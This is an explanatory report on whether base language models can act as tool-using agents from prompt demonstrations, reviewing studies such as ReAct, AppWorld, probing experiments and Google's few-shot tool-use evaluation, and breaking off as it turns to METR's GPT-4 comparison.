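# Tool use and subagent delegation learned from prompt examples by language models not trained as agents

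## How a text predictor can be made to act as an agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model continues from the result, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Companies that sell agents train their models extensively for this. A model without that training only continues text, but a record of an agent at work is also text, so anyone can paste one into the prompt, add a new task below it, and let the model continue the pattern. Researchers disagree about how much this can achieve. Some think pretraining gives the model a latent ability that good examples bring out, while others think agent training creates most of the ability. Much depends on the pretraining data.

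### How developers build a language model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model. When given a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

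Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers and good tool use, or they let it attempt tasks and use a reward to make successful attempts more likely. Lambert calls tool use "a trained skill" in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from his course on post-training. Developers of commercial agents clearly do train this skill, but that does not mean such training is necessary.

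Many developers now insert a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The paper uses it for a phase that mixes specialised data (code, mathematics, text laid out as instructions and answers) into the general pretraining data, usually with fewer tokens than pretraining and more than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes mid-training as a bridge between the two stages. A model that has gone through mid-training but not post-training still counts as a base model.

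This matters here because the specialised data can include records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe for one such stage. They write that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. Their mid-training corpus includes over a million agent trajectories, with some 30 million tool calls. These trajectories make up about a tenth of the blend. The model is trained to predict only the agent's own text in them, not the tools' output, because training on both hurt later results.

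### Learning from examples in the prompt

The idea that a prompt could replace training became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a natural-language instruction, a few demonstrations or both, followed by a new case to complete, without changing any of its weights. They called this in-context learning. A test was "zero-shot" if the prompt contained no demonstrations, "one-shot" if it contained one, and "few-shot" if it contained more, typically the 10 to 100 that fitted into a context window of 2,048 tokens. The tasks were short, such as translating a sentence, unscrambling a word or adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 generally did better with more demonstrations, and larger models gained more from them than smaller ones.

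Brown and colleagues left open what was going on inside. The model might learn a new task on the spot, or it might recognise one it had met in pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the second possibility. On their account the model infers a hidden "concept" that the examples share and continues accordingly:

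p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Examples raise the probability of the right concept, which is the last term in the formula. They don't improve what the model can do once it has that concept. If agent work follows this pattern, demonstrations will help a model much only if it has already absorbed something like agent behaviour. But Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on a small synthetic dataset, so the formula may not hold for forty-step software repairs.

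### One tool call, step by step

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to taking actions. The researchers showed Google's PaLM-540B between one and six records of a person solving similar tasks, without changing the model's weights. Each record interleaved thoughts, actions and observations; the annotators typed what they were thinking next to what they did. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model had three plain-text actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer.

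LangChain, a library for building agents, turned this scheme into reusable code, and a simplified version of its layout will do to follow one call through. The example is invented. Someone writes this prompt:

```
Task: How many lines are there in notes.txt?
Thought: A command can count them.
Action: wc -l notes.txt
Observation: 212 notes.txt
Thought: The file has 212 lines.
Answer: 212

Task: Which file in the reports folder is the largest?
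Thought:
```

The block at the top is the demonstration. The new task follows, and the prompt breaks off at the point where a thought should come. A base model given this text continues it:

```
Listing the files by size will show it.
Action: ls -S reports | head -n 1
```

At this point the model has only written a line of text that looks like a command, and nothing has been run. If it follows the demonstration, its next word will be "Observation", which the scaffold has set as a stop sequence, a string at which generation ends. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) already lists this setting among the useful parameters of OpenAI's original text-completion page. The scaffold then passes the model's text to a parser, which looks for a line beginning with "Action:" and takes the rest of the line as the command. If the model has written "I will now list the files" instead, the parser finds no command and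 the step fails, even if listing the files was the right thing to do.

Here the parser finds the command, and the scaffold runs it. Suppose the computer returns "march.csv". The scaffold pastes that into the text after the word "Observation:", adds a new "Thought:", and sends the whole document back to the model, demonstration included. It has to send everything, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* has a nice illustration: its author told a bare chatbot that his shirt was blue, asked what colour his shirt was, and got no answer until his code replayed the earlier messages. On this second pass the model writes the rest:

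```
Thought: The first file listed is the largest.
Answer: march.csv
```

The loop ends when the parser finds "Answer:". A long task repeats the same cycle many times, and the document grows at each step. A tool call can also hand work to a subagent, since the program behind the call can be another run of the model.

Now take away the stop sequence. The model does not pause after its command, because a base model has no notion of waiting for anything. In the demonstration an observation follows the action, so it writes one:

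```
Action: ls -S reports | head -n 1
Observation: summary_final.pdf
Thought: The largest file is summary_final.pdf.
Answer: summary_final.pdf

Task: How many images are in the photos folder?
```

No command ran, and the folder may not contain such a file. The model made up the tool's result, drew a conclusion from it and then invented the next task. Ordinary pretraining encourages this because it usually scores the model on every token of a document, so a model trained on terminal logs has practised predicting what the computer prints as well as what the user types. To prevent this, LangChain's code stops generation at "Observation" by default.

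Post-trained models also invent tool results when nothing interrupts them. iter.ca's *Getting chat-tuned models to act kinda like base models* describes eliciting this deliberately by giving Claude instructions for tools that do not exist. After writing a call, Claude writes the web page or file contents itself. With real tools, the company's interface treats a call as a stop sequence, so users don't see this. Stop sequences sometimes fail. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in tool use, cites a software bug report in which a model ran past the "Observation:" stop and fabricated the tool's response.

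The model cannot check whether an observation is true, because only the scaffold connects its text to the world. In Educated Guesswork's agent, the temperature tool was not connected to a thermometer and always returned 25, and the model reported 25°C.

Agents built on post-trained models run on the same loop. *Toolformer* (2023) describes an early system whose developers did train the model to call tools. When the model writes a special arrow, software interrupts generation, inserts the tool's response and lets the model resume. Modern scaffolds differ mostly in format. They put the task in a chat format with markers for each speaker, describe the tools in a structured data format, and require calls in a prescribed form. Base models have had little or no practice with those conventions. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that untuned base models score near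 zero on software tasks in such scaffolds, even with many attempts per task, because they fail to operate the tools.

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe ASAP, a method that gets a base model to act as an agent without changing the model. ASAP presents the task as a plain document with headings for thoughts and simple tags around commands and results. When the model writes the tag that closes a command, generation stops. The scaffold then runs the command, pastes in the output and lets the model continue, for at most 30 steps. Each attempt opens with the first three steps of an instruction-tuned model's record on the same task. This opening may take up to 64,000 tokens, about thirty times GPT-3's context window. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps do not give away the solution, but the steps can point to relevant files,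 so they can help the model more than a demonstration from a different task would.

### Three meanings of "untrained"

Papers on this subject describe very different models as base models or as untrained. Three cases need separate names.

A *record-poor base model* has had no post-training, and its training data contained almost no records of agents at work. If it can use tools after reading a demonstration, it has put the behaviour together from other material, such as code, manuals and terminal logs. People tend to imagine this case when they hear that a text predictor acted as an agent.

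A *record-rich base model* has also had no post-training, but it has been trained on many such records, usually in mid-training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model that received 340 billion tokens of agentic mid-training before any post-training. A demonstration in the prompt may merely cue a pattern that appeared thousands of times in such a model's training data.

A model may still be called a base model after many agent records have been added to its pretraining data. Qin and colleagues followed an in-house model through five stages of pretraining and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults graded by automatic tests. Agent records entered the data only in the third stage. The model solved 10.15% of the tasks on a single attempt after the second stage and 27.30% after the third. The third stage also lengthened the training documents from 8,000 tokens to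 32,000, which would help with long tasks by itself, so the agent records do not account for all of the gain. Even so, it would be misleading to quote either figure as "what a base model can do".

A *post-trained model new to the skill* is an assistant, and often a capable agent, whose training did not cover the skill being tested. The important example here is delegation to subagents, but an unfamiliar scaffold can have the same effect. In a case from Lambert's lecture, one model solved 34.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold it knew and 3.8% in one it did not. The low score had little to do with the model's ability to repair software, since reinforcement learning in the unfamiliar scaffold raised it to 26.4%, while the same training in the familiar scaffold added 0.6 points.

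The following sections give each result one of these labels. Some labels are guesses, because record-poor and record-rich differ only by degree and developers often give few details about their mid-training.

### Why anyone tests a model before it is an agent

Even if post-training makes better agents, developers have a practical reason to test for agent abilities before it. They save many checkpoints, or snapshots, during pretraining and must choose one to post-train. Yu and colleagues call this choice "high-stakes" because developers must make it before investing the compute and engineering needed to reveal a checkpoint's agent abilities. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) argues that altering a model's core abilities after pretraining is very expensive and often works poorly, so a developer wants to know early whether the data mix needs changing. Developers could give every checkpoint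 a little agent training and then test it, but that costs money each time and changes the model under test.

Safety evaluators want to know whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a network. A model that gets the tool format wrong will fail such a test however much it knows about networks. Someone else with better prompts or a few days of fine-tuning may get much more out of the same model, a difference called the elicitation gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents careful elicitation as the way to avoid underestimating models. The institute has also measured one source of error, the computing budget. According to The Decoder, larger budgets raised agents' success rates by up to 25 percent in its tests. The EU's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation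 and match the capabilities of potential misusers, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it seems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

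A developer comparing checkpoints needs an equal test, and can accept a prompt that underrates all of them by a similar amount. A safety evaluator needs to measure something close to the most the model can do, and should use whatever help a determined outsider would use. Outsiders can rarely run either kind of test on the most interesting models. iter.ca criticizes frontier laboratories for not letting the public use their frontier base models, and METR's experiment with the base version of GPT-4 is a rare case of an outside evaluator getting access. Most of the evidence therefore comes from base models whose weights anyone can download.

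## The case that examples bring out an ability already present

People leave written records of their work at computers. They paste terminal sessions into bug reports, describe on forums what they tried and what the machine printed, and write tutorials that show each command with its output below. A model that predicts such text well has learned much about how the work is done, for instance that a programmer whose test fails will usually open the file named in the error message. On the latent-ability view, acting as an agent mostly means continuing text like this, so the demonstration in the prompt only has to make clear which kind of text comes next and need not teach the model how to search a folder or recover from an error.

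The best argument that examples bring out an existing ability is how little text they contain. Two worked examples come to a few thousand tokens, while pretraining uses at least hundreds of billions. If a model fails at a task and then does it well after seeing two examples, the examples can hardly contain most of what it needed. This fits Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, in which examples help the model recognize something it learned in pretraining. If this view is right, a handful of examples should sometimes work as well as training on many thousands, and researchers who look inside a model should find traces of abilities that its output does not show.

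### A few examples against many thousands

The early evidence came from ReAct (2022), in which Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a base model with no training in tool use. Its training data almost certainly contained few transcripts of language-model agents, since hardly anyone had published any yet. The paper used four tests. HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and in FEVER the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does chores in a simulated house, sometimes with more than 50 places to search. In WebShop, the player buys a product that fits a description from a site that lists 1.18 million products.

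For comparison, they removed the thoughts from the same demonstrations, leaving only the actions and observations. They also quoted the scores of systems that other researchers had trained for each test.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Actions only | Thoughts and actions | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6 | 25.7% | 27.4% | 67.5% |
| FEVER | 3 | 58.9% | 60.9% | 89.5% |
| ALFWorld | 2 | 45% | 71% | 37% |
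| WebShop | 1 | 30.1% | 40.0% | 29.1% |

The ALFWorld result is the more striking one because PaLM, given two examples, beat BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore. The trained WebShop system had learned from 1,012 human trajectories, and a version with further reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions did no better (28.7%).

The comparison somewhat overstates how well prompting did. The 71% came from the best of six prompts, which averaged 57% and went as low as 48%. BUTLER was also a weak baseline. Micheli and Fleuret had fine-tuned GPT-2, a far smaller model, on 3,553 tasks and done much better than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues mention that system in a footnote but left it out of the comparison because it was trained on all the types of chore together.

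The trained systems stayed far ahead on the two question-answering tests. They had been trained on about 140,000 and 90,000 samples, according to Google's summary by Yao and colleagues. Wikipedia barely helped PaLM with HotpotQA. PaLM scored 29.4% by reasoning from memory without a tool, and its best score, 35.1%, came from a hybrid that fell back on memory when searching didn't produce an answer in time. In a sample of ReAct's failures, the researchers attributed 47% to bad reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

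Model size also mattered. In the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct prompts did worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories made ReAct the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompted result from the 540-billion one. But a prompted model had written all of those trajectories, so the improvement doesn't necessarily show that training created the ability.

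Instruction tuning seems to help as well. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) quotes a score of 78.4% on ALFWorld for the same method with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3. In the paper's own tests of eight smaller open models, gemma-2-9b-it did best, outperforming four base models, including its own base version. PaLM's results show that a base model can act as an agent from examples, but not that it does so as well as a model with even general post-training.

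### Choosing which examples to show

Yao and colleagues wrote their demonstrations by hand and reused them for every task of the same type. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied how much choosing examples for each task could improve results. They used GPT-4o, a post-trained model that OpenAI sold with tool calling built in. They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent runs errands in nine simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping, by writing code that can call 457 functions.

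To build a pool of demonstrations, the researchers had the agent attempt 147 practice tasks and kept the attempts that passed automatic checks. They put these successes into the prompt when the agent retried the tasks it had failed, and ended up with working trajectories for 141 tasks. For each new task, software picked the trajectories whose task descriptions matched most closely. When the prompt had room for two, choosing a pair that together covered the new task worked slightly better than using the two closest matches, which may be nearly the same.

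Without a demonstration, GPT-4o solved 35.1% of AppWorld's normal test tasks. One hand-written trajectory raised this to 50.6%, a random trajectory from the pool to 58.9%, and the most similar one to 64.0%. Two trajectories chosen as a pair raised it to 65.8%, and the average step count fell from 21.9 to 11.5. The agent also became more consistent. Each scenario has three variants, and the share of scenarios in which it solved all three rose from 15.2% to 53.6%.

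A random trajectory therefore gave 23.8 of the 30.7 points. Nearly any session in AppWorld would show most of what GPT-4o had been missing, presumably how to log in, look up a function and report that a task is done. That fits the latent-ability view quite well, as does the fact that the model had written all of the demonstrations in the pool itself, with retries and a checker.

The scaffold resends the demonstrations at every step, so each additional trajectory adds on the order of 100,000 tokens to a task. Gupta and colleagues tried two methods that use fewer tokens. In one, a planner split the task into subtasks, and the agent's prompt included short trajectories of similar subtasks. This did worse than the ordinary loop, probably because the planner split the task before any app had responded. In the other, software searched the pool after each step for up to two thoughts similar to the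 model's latest one. It added the step containing each match, and the step after it, to the end of the prompt. These snippets stayed for one step before new ones replaced them.

Snippets add very little overhead and generally helped, though less than whole trajectories. Gupta and colleagues recommend using as many trajectories as resources allow and adding a few snippets, but their own final figures make the advice about snippets look doubtful. When the prompt already had two well-chosen trajectories, adding snippets left the score on the normal test set at 65.8%. On a harder set, with apps that no demonstration covered, the score went from 38.7% to 38.2%.

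They also compared their agent, a prompted GPT-4o, with eleven agents that another team had trained for AppWorld from the open model Qwen-2.5-32B. On the normal tasks, GPT-4o beat all but the best trained agent, which scored 71.3%. On the tasks with unfamiliar apps, it lost to three, the best of which scored 45.7%. It is hard to conclude much from this about prompting and training, because GPT-4o may have been the stronger model to begin with. A fair test would prompt and train the same model.

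The study has a more basic limit as evidence about base models, because GPT-4o had already been through post-training. The 30-point gain shows how much good prompts can add on top of that training. Post-training may have given GPT-4o the ability or made it better at using examples, and the experiment can't separate these effects from what the model learned in pretraining.

### Signals inside the model

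Researchers can also look for a latent ability in the model's internal computations. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Researchers can fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to these numbers. If a probe can predict something that the model's output doesn't reflect, the hidden states contain information that the model isn't using.

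Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tried this on the decision whether a task needs a tool. They built 18 environments with tasks that ranged from trivial, such as adding 20 and 20, to impossible without a tool, such as looking up an invented person. They ran six post-trained models from the Qwen3 and Llama families without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They then fitted a probe to the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, using 900 tasks, and tested it on 2,250 others.

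The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The models' own tool calls separated the two kinds of task much less well. The smallest model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to think first about whether they needed a tool cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. It wrote that it was going to call a tool but never produced a valid call. The probe's AUROC for this model was 0.93.

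Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or one saying the opposite. Tool calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7%. Adding the sentence achieved most of the benefit without changing the models' weights.

"Know" is too strong a word here, because the probe learned from 900 labelled tasks and could have picked up that huge numbers and obscure names tend to go with failure. Its AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. But a signal that predicts failure doesn't by itself give the model the ability to decide what to do.

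In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-8B's tool calls on and off by changing its hidden state. They used pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. The model called its file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states at layer 24 over 300 pairs and called the result a tool-call vector. The model started a tool call every time they added this vector on held-out "discuss" prompts, and never did when they subtracted it on "write" prompts.

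The vector also worked for web searches, database queries and emails once its length was adjusted. It was less reliable in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where adding it produced a tool call at 70.0% of the points where Qwen3-8B would have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

With the tools and the call format described in the prompt, Qwen3-8B assigned a probability of 0.85 to opening a tool call even when the verb was neutral, such as "handle" or "process". Verbs like "discuss" cut this to 0.004. Gong and colleagues traced the drop to internal features that were more active after such verbs and that pushed against the tool-call vector. Switching off five of these features, out of about 655,000, raised the call rate on the "discuss" prompts to 25.5%. This bears on the latent-ability view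 because the model tended to call the tool by default, and the wording of the request suppressed the call. The researchers found a similar pattern in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

This is a good demonstration that a model can be ready to do something without showing it. But all seven models have a special token that opens a tool call, and their developers had trained them to use it, so their readiness to call tools may well come from that training. Gong and colleagues also checked only whether the models began a call, not whether the call named a suitable tool or had valid arguments.

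Evidence from base models is scarcer and more mixed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, compared several base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from a few requests that called for it, then matched each new request's hidden state to the nearest average. In one test with ten similar tools per request, the base version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the right tool's name 6% of the time, which is worse than picking at random, but its hidden state matched the right tool's average 47% of the time. The instruction-tuned version wrote the right name 71% of the time.

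In another test, the averages from the base version also worked on the tuned version, and vice versa, keeping 78 to 93% of their accuracy in the middle layers. Tuning seems to have left much of Gemma's internal representation in place and changed how the model used it, which fits the view that the ability was already present.

As a control, Wu and colleagues gave the same requests to a small text encoder, a program that turns a sentence into numbers reflecting its meaning and never calls a tool. Matching requests by these numbers was right 75% of the time, better than using Gemma's hidden state. The signal in the hidden state may therefore reflect little more than the request's topic. A model that can tell a request about the weather from one about a flight has the information it needs to choose a tool. It still has to turn that information into a call, and the base version of Gemma mostly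 couldn't. The answer format wasn't the only obstacle, because the model still did badly when the researchers wrote the start of the answer for it.

Other base models did not have this trouble. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the right tool name 63% of the time on the ten-tool test, and the base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote tool calls well on a separate benchmark, with or without help. It is unclear how many records of tool use each model's training data contained, and this could explain the difference. Wu and colleagues say it "remains open" which training stage builds the mechanism.

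Post-training can hide an ability as well as bring one out, so a base model may perform better or worse than its post-trained version. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 on recalling area figures, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.59.

### Do examples teach the format or the skill?

A demonstration could help by showing the format the scaffold expects, meaning its labels, action names and stopping points, or by showing how to choose a good next action. If the model lacked only the format, it must already have had the skill, so the objection people sometimes raise, that examples "only teach the format", is consistent with the latent-ability view.

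The format can make an enormous difference. When Gong and colleagues deleted the description of the call format but kept the list of tools, the probability that Qwen3-8B would open a tool call on a neutral request fell from 0.85 to less than one in a million. ASAP's plain-document prompts are based on the same idea.

Some of what examples supply is factual detail about a particular tool, rather than format or skill. Emergence AI's *Learning API Functionality from In-Context Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, describes agents that had to learn how tools worked from records of past calls, without documentation. In a simulated shop, order numbers had to begin with "#". The agent left it off, and the shop's software replied "Order does not exist". A second language model, which reviewed the attempts and wrote guidelines from them,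 was also misled, and in two trials it wrote that the "#" should be removed. When the researchers added the correct rule by hand, the success rate rose from 10% to 49%. The agent could not have learned from pretraining how this shop numbers its orders. Demonstrations contain many such facts, which is probably one reason almost any AppWorld trajectory helped GPT-4o. However, on a set of office tasks, Emergence AI found that scores fell slightly as the number of examples grew.

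A more damaging possibility is that the model is copying the examples. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reran the ReAct prompts for ALFWorld on four post-trained models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). With the usual prompts, in which both examples show the same type of chore as the task, the models succeeded 23 to 57% of the time. When both examples showed a different type of chore, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time and GPT-4 never did, even though the chores share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-3.5-Instruct succeeded 52% of the time with the usual prompts, but only 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

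When Verma and colleagues replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task, the three GPT models did about as well as before, though Claude's score fell from 56.6% to 30%. They conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting steps from the prompt rather than reasoning.

GPT-4's score of zero is a poor measure of what it could do, since it surely had some ability to put two objects on a shelf. More likely, the mismatched examples drew it toward the wrong chore. Even with matching examples, GPT-4 got only 23.3% on its 60 tasks, against an average of 57% for PaLM, an older base model. Yao and colleagues had written those prompts for a model that continues text, and the prompts may not have suited a chat model. The result with the stock phrases can even support the case for latent ability, because a model that does as well when the examples contain no reasoning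 can't have been getting its competence from the reasoning in them.

However, if every failure is blamed on the prompt, no failure can count against the view. To be worth holding, it has to predict success on tasks that don't resemble the demonstrations. AppWorld offers a little support. On tasks with unfamiliar apps, well-chosen trajectories scored 38.7%, compared with 33.6% for the single hand-written one. But that gain was only 5 points, against 15 on the normal tasks, so much of the benefit depends on resemblance, and these results again come from GPT-4o. ReAct remains the better evidence on base models, but all its ALFWorld prompts used examples of the same type of chore as the task.

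Examples may sometimes do more than bring out an ability already present. A model trained only on text from before 1931 has written Python from examples in its prompt, and it can't have learned Python beforehand.

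## The case that training makes the agent

People who think training creates the ability can accept that a base model has learned what a sensible command looks like, and that a demonstration is often enough to get one. They doubt that the model will still be doing well at the thirtieth command. By then an agent has had to notice wrong results before relying on them, find another way when a step failed, and judge whether the task was finished.

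Pretraining gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The model predicts the next token of a document that someone else wrote, and if its prediction is wrong, the next prediction still starts from the correct text. Tutorials also usually show the commands that worked and rarely the failed attempts that came before them. Forum threads about difficult bugs do record failed attempts, so a base model has seen some recovery, but probably much less than an agent needs.

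Catching and repairing mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It then succeeds in 0.95^30, or 21%, of its attempts. If it caught and repaired half of its mistakes, it would succeed in 47%. Real steps are not independent and many mistakes are harmless, but a model can look competent on single tool calls and still fail at most whole tasks.

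### Copying someone who already knows the answer

There is also a theoretical argument that a good predictor can make a bad agent. In *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert, but the records don't mention what the expert knew.

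As a predictor, the model does well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. Now the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, as its probabilities suggest, and then predicts a prize with certainty, because in its training data a prize followed every choice. If t is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the two calculations are:

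```
The expert chose:  P(prize | a)     = sum over t of P(prize | t, a) × P(t | a) = 1
The model chose:   P(prize | do(a)) = sum over t of P(prize | t, a) × P(t)     = 1/2
```

The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, so the first line uses P(t | a). The notation "do(a)" marks an action that the model must not treat as evidence about the prize, such as its own choice. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the mistake of treating the model's own action as evidence about the world. The records also contain no frogs, so the model can't learn from them what to do after a wrong guess.

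Something similar could happen in software repair. A programmer who already suspects the cause of a bug opens the right file at once. A model that imitates records of this work may also open a file at once, whether or not it is the right one, and carry on as if the bug must be there.

The argument proves that imitation by prediction can fail, but not that it usually does in language models. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the observations contain what the expert knew, and a terminal prints a lot of information, including error messages. They also show that a different training signal can teach a model to treat its own actions correctly.

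Su, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba make a more practical version of the case in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025). They argue that general-purpose base models lack "agentic inductive biases", or built-in leanings towards acting as an agent. Post-training then has to teach the abilities and the desired conduct at the same time, and they think these two aims interfere with each other. They trained base models from the Qwen3 family on about 300 billion further tokens of agent and reasoning data before post-training. Their finished agent, with 30 billion parameters, scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. They quote 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, and 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

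Su and colleagues did this extra training by ordinary next-token prediction. If it worked as they say, a model can learn to act as an agent by predicting text that contains enough examples of agents acting. The better version of the training view is therefore that ordinary text contains too few such examples, and it applies mainly to base models that saw few of them in training.

### Google's test of few-shot tool use

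The best-known experimental evidence against prompting is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether demonstrations of tool use improve a model's answers. Earlier papers had mostly found that they do, but tended to compare one favoured method with weak alternatives on a single model.

The researchers compared five ways of prompting a model to use a tool:

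- **SelfAsk:** the model breaks the question into simpler ones and searches for each.
- **Inline:** the model writes a call in square brackets in the middle of its answer, and software inserts the result.
- **Interleaving:** software uses each sentence of the model's reasoning as a search query.
- **Check & Fix:** the model checks each step against a tool's output and rewrites it if it is wrong.
- **RARR:** the model finishes its answer, then writes questions to verify it, searches and revises.

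The models could use Google Search for StrategyQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts, and a calculator for GSM8K and DROP, whose questions need arithmetic. The four models were Flan-UL2, two sizes of Flan-PaLM, and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. All four had been instruction-tuned, so they were post-trained models, but tool use was new to them.

Much of the work went into making the comparison fair. Every method used the same tools. The researchers wrote 184 new demonstrations because the models had probably seen the popular published ones in training. They tested each method with three, five and seven demonstrations. They also tested three ways of answering without a tool. One was plain step-by-step reasoning. The other two used the SelfAsk and Inline prompts with the tool switched off, so the model made up the tool's output. In all, they ran 342 experiments of 250 or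 500 answers each.

The table shows the best method with and without a tool for two of the models, averaged over the three prompts. The MuSiQue and DROP scores measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Questions | Tool | GPT-3, no tool | GPT-3, tool | Flan-PaLM-540B, no tool | Flan-PaLM-540B, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Search | 75 | 72 | 82 | 81 |
| MuSiQue | Search | 29 | 34 | 33 | 36 |
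| DROP | Calculator | 61 | 56 | 76 | 75 |
| GSM8K | Calculator | 58 | 59 | 71 | 70 |

A tool clearly helped only on MuSiQue, and a real calculator could lower accuracy. With the Inline prompts, Flan-PaLM-540B averaged 65% on GSM8K when software ran its calculations and 71% when the model made up the results. Tools did not help more on questions made harder by obscure people and places or by large numbers.

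Tool use also made the prompts five to ten times as long, and the models generated two to five times as much text. On the search questions, Flan-PaLM-540B processed 353 prompt tokens without a tool and up to 4,729 with one. Using more tokens didn't generally improve the answers, though on the search questions the token-heavy methods that revised a finished answer did beat those that searched while producing one.

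Most methods produced a tool call over 90% of the time, so the models weren't simply failing to use their tools. When the researchers examined 50 wrong answers, they attributed about 60% of the search errors and 80% of the calculator errors to a badly chosen query or calculation. In one of their examples, Flan-UL2 failed both to check an intermediate answer and to stop. The question was which administrative area contains the town where the radio station KPRM is licensed, and the correct answer is Hubbard County. The first intermediate answer was Houston, which is wrong. The model used it anyway, generated a question about what contains Houston, got Texas, generated another about what contains Texas, and answered "The United States".

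In *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, a post about the results on Google's research blog, Jacovi (2024) wrote that training models to use tools "seems to be more promising". The experiments showed that prompting helped little, but they can't show whether training would help more, because they included no model trained on these tools.

The models could also easily do without tools on these questions. A large model can often answer a StrategyQA question from memory, but it needs a tool to rename a file. Jacovi and colleagues call for tests in which models cannot rely on what they already know. AppWorld is such a test, and examples nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on it. The Google result therefore holds for question answering with models from 2022 and 2023, and the blog post's title is too broad for today's models.

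### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Testing the same model before and after training helps show what the training adds. METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do, was able to make this comparison with GPT-4 in March 2024.

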